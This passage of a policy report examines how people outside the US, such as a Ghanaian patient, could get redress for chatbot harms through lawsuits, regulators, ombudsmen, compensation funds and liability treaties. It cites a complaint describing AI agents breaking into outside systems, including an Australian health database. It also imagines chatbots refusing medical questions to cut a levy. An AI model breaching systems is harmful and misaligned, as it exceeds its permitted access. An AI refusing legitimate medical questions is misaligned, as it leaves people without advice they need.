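A foreign government can also sue in the company's home court, as British Columbia has done over Tumbler Ridge, and can pay for experts that Esi could not afford. But American courts usually require the government itself to have suffered a loss. In *Estados Unidos Mexicanos v. DeCoster* (2000), a federal appeals court would not let Mexico sue on behalf of Mexican workers over discrimination at an egg farm in Maine. An American state could have sued for its residents, but the court would not extend that right to a foreign country without a clear sign from the Supreme Court or the political branches.

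Ghana could instead claim the cost of treating kidney patients in its public hospitals. Governments tried this against tobacco companies. In 1998, 46 American states settled claims for smoking-related costs in return for about $206 billion over 25 years. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Ukraine then sued the industry in the United States over their health spending. A federal appeals court dismissed their claims in 2001, ruling that the governments' losses were too remote because they arose only through injuries to smokers. The American states had faced the same objection but settled before appeals courts could resolve it.

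The European Community sued tobacco companies over cigarette smuggling and did better in negotiations than in court. Philip Morris agreed in 2004 to pay it about $1.25 billion over 12 years. RJ Reynolds kept litigating, and in 2016 the US Supreme Court ended the main claim by ruling that private plaintiffs suing under the federal racketeering statute must show an injury inside the United States.

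Canadian provinces had more success in their own courts. They passed laws that let them recover health costs from tobacco companies without tracing each patient's illness to smoking, and in 2025 a judge approved a C$32.5 billion settlement with the companies' Canadian subsidiaries, most of it for the provinces and territories. The process took more than 20 years and succeeded partly because the subsidiaries had a profitable business in Canada. A similar Ghanaian statute would solve the problem of remoteness, but it would not help Ghana collect from a company with no business or assets there.

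Mexico sued Smith & Wesson and other American gun companies in Boston in 2021, seeking up to $10 billion for violence by drug cartels that used their guns. A 2005 federal law shields gun companies from most suits over crimes committed with their products, unless the companies knowingly broke the law. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided illegal sales. AI companies have no such federal protection, so the ruling matters less to a government suing over a chatbot's own answers. But a government that blames a developer for what criminals did with a general-purpose model could lose on similar grounds.

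### The suit by advocacy groups

On 12 November 2026, four American advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They want the court to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026) and ask for no damages. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, describes AI agents that broke into outside computer systems, including an Australian government health database. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. If that is right, damages could not compensate the victims afterward, which strengthens the argument for a court order before harm occurs.

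California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private plaintiff seek a court order if it has lost money or property because of the defendant's conduct. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter the conduct, so it doesn't need an injured client.

If it succeeded, this action would help people outside the United States more than any other described here, because a company can't confine a halt in training to California. But it is also among the least likely to succeed in full, because judges can decline cases under this law that would require them to manage complex economic policy, and ordering five companies to stop their research would come close to that. A narrower order, such as one requiring stronger barriers around agents during tests, would be easier to supervise and would still protect computer systems in other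 countries.

### Objections to relying on public authorities

Critics of regulators worry first about capture, meaning that officials come to serve the companies they oversee. They can point to Nigeria's data protection commission, which set aside its own orders in a confidential deal and then ran awareness campaigns with Meta. Its spokesman said that it aims "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". Defenders can reply that the deal at least got commitments from a company that had threatened to leave. A better reply is that private groups can act when a regulator does not, as they did in Lagos and Nairobi, provided the law lets them go to court and they can afford to.

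Small budgets seriously limit what regulators can do in cases that need technical evidence. A small agency could not easily work out why a model gives different drug advice in Twi, for example, but countries could share a testing laboratory for such cases. Other faults are easy to see, and recognising what Grok was producing did not take an engineer. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team was also small, with two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users.

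A government that has the power to block dangerous chatbots can also use it to block one that criticises the president. In 2021 Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari, and a West African regional court later ruled the suspension unlawful. Governments can reduce this danger by requiring a judge's approval, published reasons and an end date for every block. These safeguards don't help much where judges fear the government, and people in such countries may be safer if the government doesn't have this power.

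A country that acts against an American company may also face retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The next month, he announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing Brazilian court orders against American social media companies among other complaints. Vergnolle writes that European regulators are under intense American pressure to enforce less. The EU's investigation of Grok was still undecided in December 2026, more than ten months after Indonesia and Malaysia had imposed and lifted their blocks. Some of that delay may be because a formal investigation has to meet a higher standard of proof than an emergency block.

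Retaliation has not stopped every country from regulating. Brazil passed a strict law on children's online safety two months after the tariff announcement. Several countries acting together would be harder to single out, and rules that apply equally to DeepSeek and OpenAI would be harder to call an attack on American business. But a small country that sells much of what it makes to the United States has good reason to be cautious about using whatever legal powers it has.

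### What would show that regulators deter

A company planning its next product cares about what it will actually pay, rather than the announced fines that newspapers report. For each case, regulators would need to publish the sum they imposed, the sum they collected and the date. They would also need to publish the changes they ordered and have an independent party test whether the company made them. Nigeria's data protection settlement would meet almost none of these requirements.

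In the earlier worked example, extending the safety measure abroad cost the developer $32 million a year and saved it $4 million in payouts. Regulators would have to make omitting the measure cost the developer at least another $28 million a year. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that some authority abroad will catch the developer, the fine it pays when caught must be at least $140 million. If authorities collect only 11% of the fines they impose, they would have to impose nearly $1.3 billion. A block could replace some or all of the fine, but only if it would cost the developer a comparable amount of profit.

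Companies' conduct would be more convincing evidence of deterrence than their payments. If regulators deter companies, those companies should take more care before they launch products in countries that have acted against them. Researchers could check whether xAI's next image generator refuses requests to undress people in photos from the day it launches in Indonesia, and compare that with its behavior in a country that has a similar law but never blocked Grok. They could also check whether other developers, without being ordered to, notified Brazilians before training on their posts. If companies still fix such problems only after each government complains, regulators are stopping harm after it begins rather than deterring it.

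## What ombudsmen, complaint bodies and compensation funds can do

Neither the fines on Meta nor the blocks on Grok seem to have brought any money to people already hurt. An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints for free and recommends or orders a remedy. A no-fault fund compensates injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. If an ombudsman or fund existed that would take Esi's case, she could avoid hiring an American lawyer and fighting over which court should hear it.

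### What Esi would need from such a body

To help a complainant in Ghana, a complaint body would have to accept complaints from there and have the power to make the developer hand over its test records. Its award would also have to bind the developer, or the complainant would depend on the developer's goodwill.

The source of funding affects how long such a body lasts and how independent it is. A government can close an office it funds, and a company can stop funding one it dislikes. A statutory levy on the whole industry is harder to withdraw.

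Even an ombudsman with weak powers has an advantage over a court. If it receives 50 complaints about the same bad drug advice, it can warn the developer about a pattern that no single patient or doctor would notice.

Whether the body also makes people safer depends largely on whether a company's bill rises with the harm it causes.

### A flat levy and a levy based on each company's record

Suppose ten chatbot companies of equal size finance a fund that compensates every victim in full. Nine each cause $10 million of harm a year and the tenth causes $30 million, so the fund needs $120 million a year, ignoring its running costs. The tenth company could halve its harm by spending $5 million a year on better testing.

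Under a flat levy, each company pays $12 million. If the tenth company does the testing, the fund needs only $105 million and everyone's levy falls to $10.5 million. The testing costs the company $5 million and saves it only $1.5 million, so it would do better to skip it. Its nine rivals save $13.5 million between them without paying for the testing. If each company pays for its own harm instead, the testing cuts the tenth company's levy from $30 million to $15 million, leaving it $10 million better off after the cost of testing. Victims receive full compensation either way.

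A flat excise tax on vaccines pays for the American fund for injuries from routine vaccines, according to *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The tax is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, however many injuries the manufacturer's vaccine has caused. In American insurance for workplace injuries, by contrast, larger employers with bad records pay higher premiums. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that workplace deaths would be more than a fifth higher without this insurance. But some employers also keep their premiums down by discouraging injured workers from claiming.

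A levy based on claims is no better than a flat one if few victims claim. If only one in ten of the tenth company's victims applied to the fund, the testing would again save it just $1.5 million. The fund could instead estimate the total harm, for example from hospital surveys, and charge the company for all of it. After *Williams*, an American court can't use punitive damages that way, but a legislature has more freedom when it sets a levy.

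### Three bodies that can only recommend

Canada announced an ombudsman for people harmed abroad by Canadian companies in 2018 and launched the office, the Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise (CORE), the next year. CORE reviewed complaints about mining, oil and gas, and clothing companies. Narcity's *Advocates attack Carney government's elimination of ombudsperson for forced labour*, a Canadian Press article from June 2026, describes CORE's main weakness, its lack of power to compel documents or witnesses. Sheri Meyerhoffer, who led CORE, reported that many major companies did not provide the substantial information she requested.

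CORE still reached some findings, including that the mining company Dynasty Gold had contributed to Uyghur forced labour in China, as a senator reminded the government in the Senate of Canada's *Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise* (2026). But the ombudsperson's post had been empty since May 2025, and staff could not move complaints forward until it was filled. At least 36 complaints were waiting, according to the Canadian Network on Corporate Accountability's *Feds leave “important” Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise leaderless for a year* (2026).

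On 4 June 2026, the government's representative told the senator that filling the post of Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise was not a low priority. A week later, Prime Minister Mark Carney disclosed that the government had eliminated the office months earlier, and noted that it had fully completed only one investigation since 2019. Campaigners had also criticized the office's record, but they wanted the government to strengthen it. In *CNCA Denounces the “Elimination” of the Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise* (2026), the CNCA wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had told the complainants about the closure, though some had risked retaliation by coming forward.

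The government argued that CORE duplicated offices with better records, such as Canada's National Contact Point. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has guidelines on how multinationals should behave. About 50 governments follow them, and each runs a contact point that hears complaints. The guidelines have expressly covered the development and sale of technology since 2023. Ghana does not take part, but the United States does, so Esi could in principle complain to the contact point in Washington.

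An OECD national contact point could offer to mediate, but could not make the company attend, produce documents or pay. The contact points have received more than 700 complaints since 2000. In 2015, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, reviewed 250 complaints from communities, workers and their supporters. It found that 14% had brought some benefit and only about 1% had directly improved the victims' conditions.

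The World Bank Group's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) has a better record. It hears complaints from people affected by projects funded by the group's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), or guaranteed by the group's insurance arm. CAO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists 63 cases in 26 countries in the year to June 2025. The office closed a record 18 of them, five through agreements between the parties. IFC managers adopted 88% of the recommendations from CAO's investigations in their action plans, though carrying them out is harder. For the previous year, CAO's *Annual Report FY 2024* (2024) lists 16 new eligible complaints and full agreements in seven cases.

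These numbers are small, but one case can concern a whole community. CAO also has some leverage that CORE lacked, because IFC can press a company it finances. If IFC had invested in the Accra start-up whose health app misled a patient, she might have been able to complain to CAO. CAO could not help someone who used a chatbot from a company IFC had not financed.

CAO depends on the bank's board to accept its findings. In June 2026, the board overruled it for the first time, rejecting its conclusion that IFC had broken its own policies when it invested in Cambodian microfinance. Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) lists lost land, hunger and increased suicide risk among the harms, and explains that IFC's managers no longer have to draw up a plan to address them. The Dutch environmental group Both ENDS and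 others asked the board to publish how each member voted and to make IFC accept the findings.

Complainants who are let down in this way have little chance in court. In 2013, Indian fishermen obtained a critical CAO report on an IFC-financed coal plant, and they later sued IFC in Washington. The US Supreme Court held in 2019 that IFC did not have absolute immunity, but the lower courts then dismissed the case because the conduct at its center took place in India.

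### Bodies whose decisions carry more weight

Meta must obey its Oversight Board when the board orders it to restore or remove a post. Facebook and Instagram users in any country can appeal to the board, which Meta created and has financed with at least $280 million through a trust. In 2023, users submitted about 400,000 appeals and the board decided around 50 cases. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, and reports that the company has made or begun about three-quarters of them. Those changes often apply worldwide, so the board's advice has probably mattered more than its binding decisions. The board cannot award money, and Meta's contribution to the trust does not rise when Meta's products do more harm.

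EU law lets users take disputes with online platforms to independent bodies that national authorities certify. The platform usually pays the fee, so a platform that faces more disputes pays more. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in about half of those they closed. Platforms are not bound by the outcome. The bodies serve only users in the EU and deal with decisions about posts and accounts, not injuries.

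Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has much stronger powers. It received roughly 300,000 complaints in the year to March 2025 and upheld about a third of those it resolved. It can require a bank to hand over documents and order it to pay more than £400,000. If the customer accepts the decision, the bank has to pay, but she may reject it and go to court instead. Banks and other financial firms fund the service through a levy and a fee for most cases, so a firm that mistreats more customers usually pays more. Customers who live outside Britain can also complain if the firm served them from an office there.

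| Body | Could someone in Ghana complain? | Who pays for it | Can it compel documents? | Does its decision bind? | Does a company's bill rise with harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, until its closure | Yes, about three Canadian industries | Canadian government | No | No | No |
| OECD contact points | Yes | Governments | No | No | No |
| CAO | Yes, about projects the group supports | World Bank Group | Only the group's own | No | No |
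| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes, about posts | Meta, through a trust | No | On individual posts | No |
| EU dispute bodies | No | Mostly platforms | No | No | Partly, through fees |
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Yes, if served from Britain | Financial firms | Yes | Yes, if the customer accepts | Yes, through awards and fees |

California could copy the British model by making developers based there comply with an ombudsman's awards to users in any country. A developer could also promise in its terms of use to pay such awards while leaving users free to sue. AI disputes would be harder to decide than bank disputes, where the records show what the customer lost, because the ombudsman would often need a doctor to work out whether a chatbot's answer had caused an injury.

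### The COVAX fund for vaccine injuries

A fund for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines came closer to what Esi needs. COVAX, the international program that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, set it up in 2021 for people in 92 economies, including Ghana and Kenya. Manufacturers could not get ordinary insurance for vaccinating billions of people, so they required governments to cover their losses from claims. Gavi's *The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme* (2021) explains that covering those losses could have been too much for poorer countries' health budgets.

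The COVAX fund for Covid vaccine injuries covers death and permanent injury. Claimants pay no fee but need supporting evidence from a registered health professional, and a panel of nurses reviews each claim. According to the University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS*, the vaccine must be the most probable cause of the harm. Claimants must choose between the fund and a lawsuit. The award is 12 times the country's GDP per person, multiplied by a factor from 0.1 to 1.5 for severity, plus $100 for each day in hospital, up to 60 days.

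Ghana's GDP per person is about $2,400. If a similar fund covered chatbots and assessed Esi's impairment at between 50 and 75%, her factor would be 1.0 and her award would be $28,800, plus up to $6,000 for time in hospital. The $28,800 would cover about 14% of her $200,000 loss and pay for less than three years of dialysis. But she could get it without an American lawyer, and it is twice the $14,400 that her lawsuit was worth under the earlier assumptions.

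The money came from a flat levy on each vaccine dose according to Oxford, and from donor contributions according to Gavi and WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program*. Both accounts can be right, since donors paid for the doses that most of these countries received. In either case, a manufacturer did not pay more if its own vaccine injured more people. WHO also lists a lower risk of lawsuits against manufacturers among the program's effects.

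Very few people used COVAX's compensation fund. *Comparative analysis of fourteen COVID-19 vaccine injury compensation systems* (Chu, Chang and Ho) reports that the fund had received 172 claims or inquiries by the end of May 2024, found 23 eligible and compensated 16 of them. South Korea, with about 52 million people, received 97,699 applications to its national fund. The Korean fund also covers medical expenses for lesser injuries, but that can hardly explain the whole difference when COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses. Many injured people probably never heard of COVAX's fund or could not get the medical evidence. Its 70% approval rate looks generous only because it leaves out ineligible claims and people who never applied. The fund will take claims until June 2027, so the final numbers may be somewhat higher.

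Funds in rich countries can disappoint claimants too. *No-Fault Compensation Schemes for COVID-19 Vaccines* (Fairgrieve, Rizzi and colleagues, 2023) says that governments and existing schemes often failed the comparatively few people with serious side effects. Chu and colleagues found that approval rates ranged from 2.6% in Britain, which requires 60% disability, to 74% in Japan. Both governments finance their own schemes, so the funding source does not explain the difference.

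The American fund for emergency treatments gives claimants one year to apply. GAO found that 1,935 of the 3,483 claims the fund had decided by June 2024 failed because they were late. Claims that received a full medical review took two years on average. By June 2026, the fund had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data*. A fund for AI injuries would need a longer deadline, since Esi might take a year to learn why her kidneys failed.

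### Treaties for oil, nuclear and air accidents

The oil pollution treaties help people collect from a company in another country. A tanker's owner is strictly liable for a spill up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The owner must carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. If the damage exceeds the limit, an international fund pays more, up to about $275 million in total. A supplementary fund raises that ceiling to about $1 billion in countries that have joined it. Courts in member countries must generally enforce each other's judgments against owners, insurers and the funds. The international fund and its predecessor have dealt with more than 150 incidents.

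Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay for the oil spill compensation fund. They pay the same rate per tonne however safe the ships they hire are, so the levy gives them little reason to choose safer ones. Large spills have still fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, probably mostly because of rules on ship design and inspection.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks to vaccine funds, nuclear treaties and responses to financial crises for principles that could apply to AI. One is channeling, where the law directs all claims to a single company so that victims do not have to work out who in a supply chain was at fault. Nuclear treaties channel claims to the plant's operator, who is liable without proof of fault. The Paris Convention and the Brussels Convention that supplements it, which mostly cover western Europe, provide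 at least €700 million through the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country where the plant is, and €300 million from the member states together.

In 1957, the United States capped what the nuclear industry could owe for an accident and promised government money on top of private insurance, because private companies would not build reactors while they faced unlimited claims. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a charge on the industry. After a big enough accident at any plant, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. This gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies created an institute that inspects all their plants, and their insurer uses the institute's ratings to set premiums. AI developers that had to pay for each other's disasters might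 similarly insist on inspecting each other's safety work.

The Montreal Convention of 1999, which governs most international flights, is the most useful precedent for someone who wants to sue at home. A passenger injured in an accident, or the family of one who dies, can sue in the country where the passenger lives if the airline flies there and does business from premises there. The airline is liable without proof of fault for up to about $200,000, and for damages above that unless it proves it was not negligent. It can't use its ticket conditions to lower that limit. But the convention rules out punitive damages, and it doesn't cover manufacturers, which is why the families of the 737 MAX victims could sue Boeing under ordinary American law.

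A similar treaty for AI would let Esi sue in Ghana and make the $100 cap void. It would need to drop the requirement that the company have premises in the country, since a chatbot company can have millions of users there and no office. It would also need a rule on enforcing judgments, because a developer may have no assets in Ghana to seize, whereas an airline that refuses to pay risks having a plane seized at the airport.

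### Whether these designs fit AI

Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how long they take to deal with, and argues that AI causes harms of every kind. Some have an identifiable victim and a measurable loss. Others could unfold within hours, like an attack on critical infrastructure, or over many years, like the spread of biased decisions or false information. A single fund could not deal with all of these, but it could start with injuries like Esi's, where its staff can compare the conversation with a medical record.

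Causation is still harder to prove than after a vaccination. A clinic records each dose, and a vaccine's possible side effects are few enough to list. For some vaccines, American officials shorten the inquiry with tables of injuries they presume the vaccine caused. A chatbot fund could do the same for drug advice. If the log shows that the model recommended a dangerous combination, and the patient suffered the injury doctors expect from it, the fund could presume the link unless the company showed another cause. No such table would work for someone who missed out on a job interview because of biased screening software, or for a mayor whom a chatbot falsely accused of bribery, as in an Australian case Tran discusses.

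Channeling is also harder. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, which raises the same problem as the start-up in Accra. Tran doubts that a fragmented industry can settle on one responsible party. A fund can avoid part of the problem by collecting its levy only from companies above a certain size, as the oil fund does, and compensating victims regardless of which company was to blame. But injuries caused by small companies then raise the levy for all the companies that pay it, rather than for the company at fault, which weakens the incentive again.

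Governments would have less reason to pay for an AI fund than they had for COVAX, because vaccination also protects people other than the recipient, while developers build chatbots mainly for profit. Tran warns that public money could encourage carelessness by making taxpayers cover the losses while companies keep the profits. An industry levy would avoid this, but companies might accept one only in return for immunity from lawsuits. If the levy were flat, that deal would compensate victims but remove one of the developers' reasons to prevent injuries.

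Tran also cites rivalry between the United States and China as an obstacle. A fund without American and Chinese developers would leave out most of the important AI companies. Older treaties have had similar gaps in membership. Neither the United States nor mainland China belongs to the international oil pollution fund, and the Soviet Union had joined no nuclear liability treaty when Chernobyl exploded in 1986.

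Shipowners, reactor operators and airlines feared large claims, and they accepted strict liability partly because it came with limits on what they would owe. AI developers have little to fear from claimants in Ghana, so they have little reason to ask for a treaty with similar terms. That could change if foreign claimants began to win cases in California.

### Proposals and a possible pilot

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan in 2025 or 2026 for an AI ombudsman or compensation fund open to people in several countries. Tran deliberately does not propose one. In November 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for compulsory insurance for AI companies, modelled on nuclear insurance, which would help foreign victims only if the policies covered them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in September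 2026, discusses the lack of effective remedies for people harmed by AI, but its subject is protection in Britain.

A few developers and governments could test the idea without a treaty. Their pilot might cover serious physical injuries in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria that followed drug advice from chatbots. Developers would agree by contract to provide conversation logs and test records, and to pay the awards. At $28,800 each, 200 awards would cost about $5.8 million, which the largest developers could easily afford.

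The pilot would first have to reach the victims. Hospitals could ask patients with kidney failure or drug poisoning whether they had followed a chatbot's advice, and researchers could compare the answers with the claims the fund received. In the earlier example, the developer extended its safety measure once it paid for 8% of the harm abroad. To reach that level, the fund would have to pay 8% of victims if awards covered the whole loss, but about 56% if they covered only 14% of it, as Esi's would under the COVAX formula.

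The fund would also have to decide claims consistently and cheaply. To check consistency, two panels could review the same files independently. If they often disagreed about what had caused an injury, the presumption would need changing. The fund should publish how long each decision took and how much it spent on administration per dollar paid out.

Serious injuries would probably be too rare in a small pilot to show whether the levy made developers more careful. Researchers could instead test the chatbots' answers. They could randomly assign each kind of drug advice to either a levy based on the company's record or a flat levy, and ask the same questions in English, Twi, Swahili and Hausa before and after the levies begin. If the record-based levy works, answers should improve more on the drugs it covers. Researchers would also need to count refusals, because a developer could reduce its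 levy by making its chatbot stop answering medical questions in the pilot countries, which would also deprive people with no doctor nearby of good advice.
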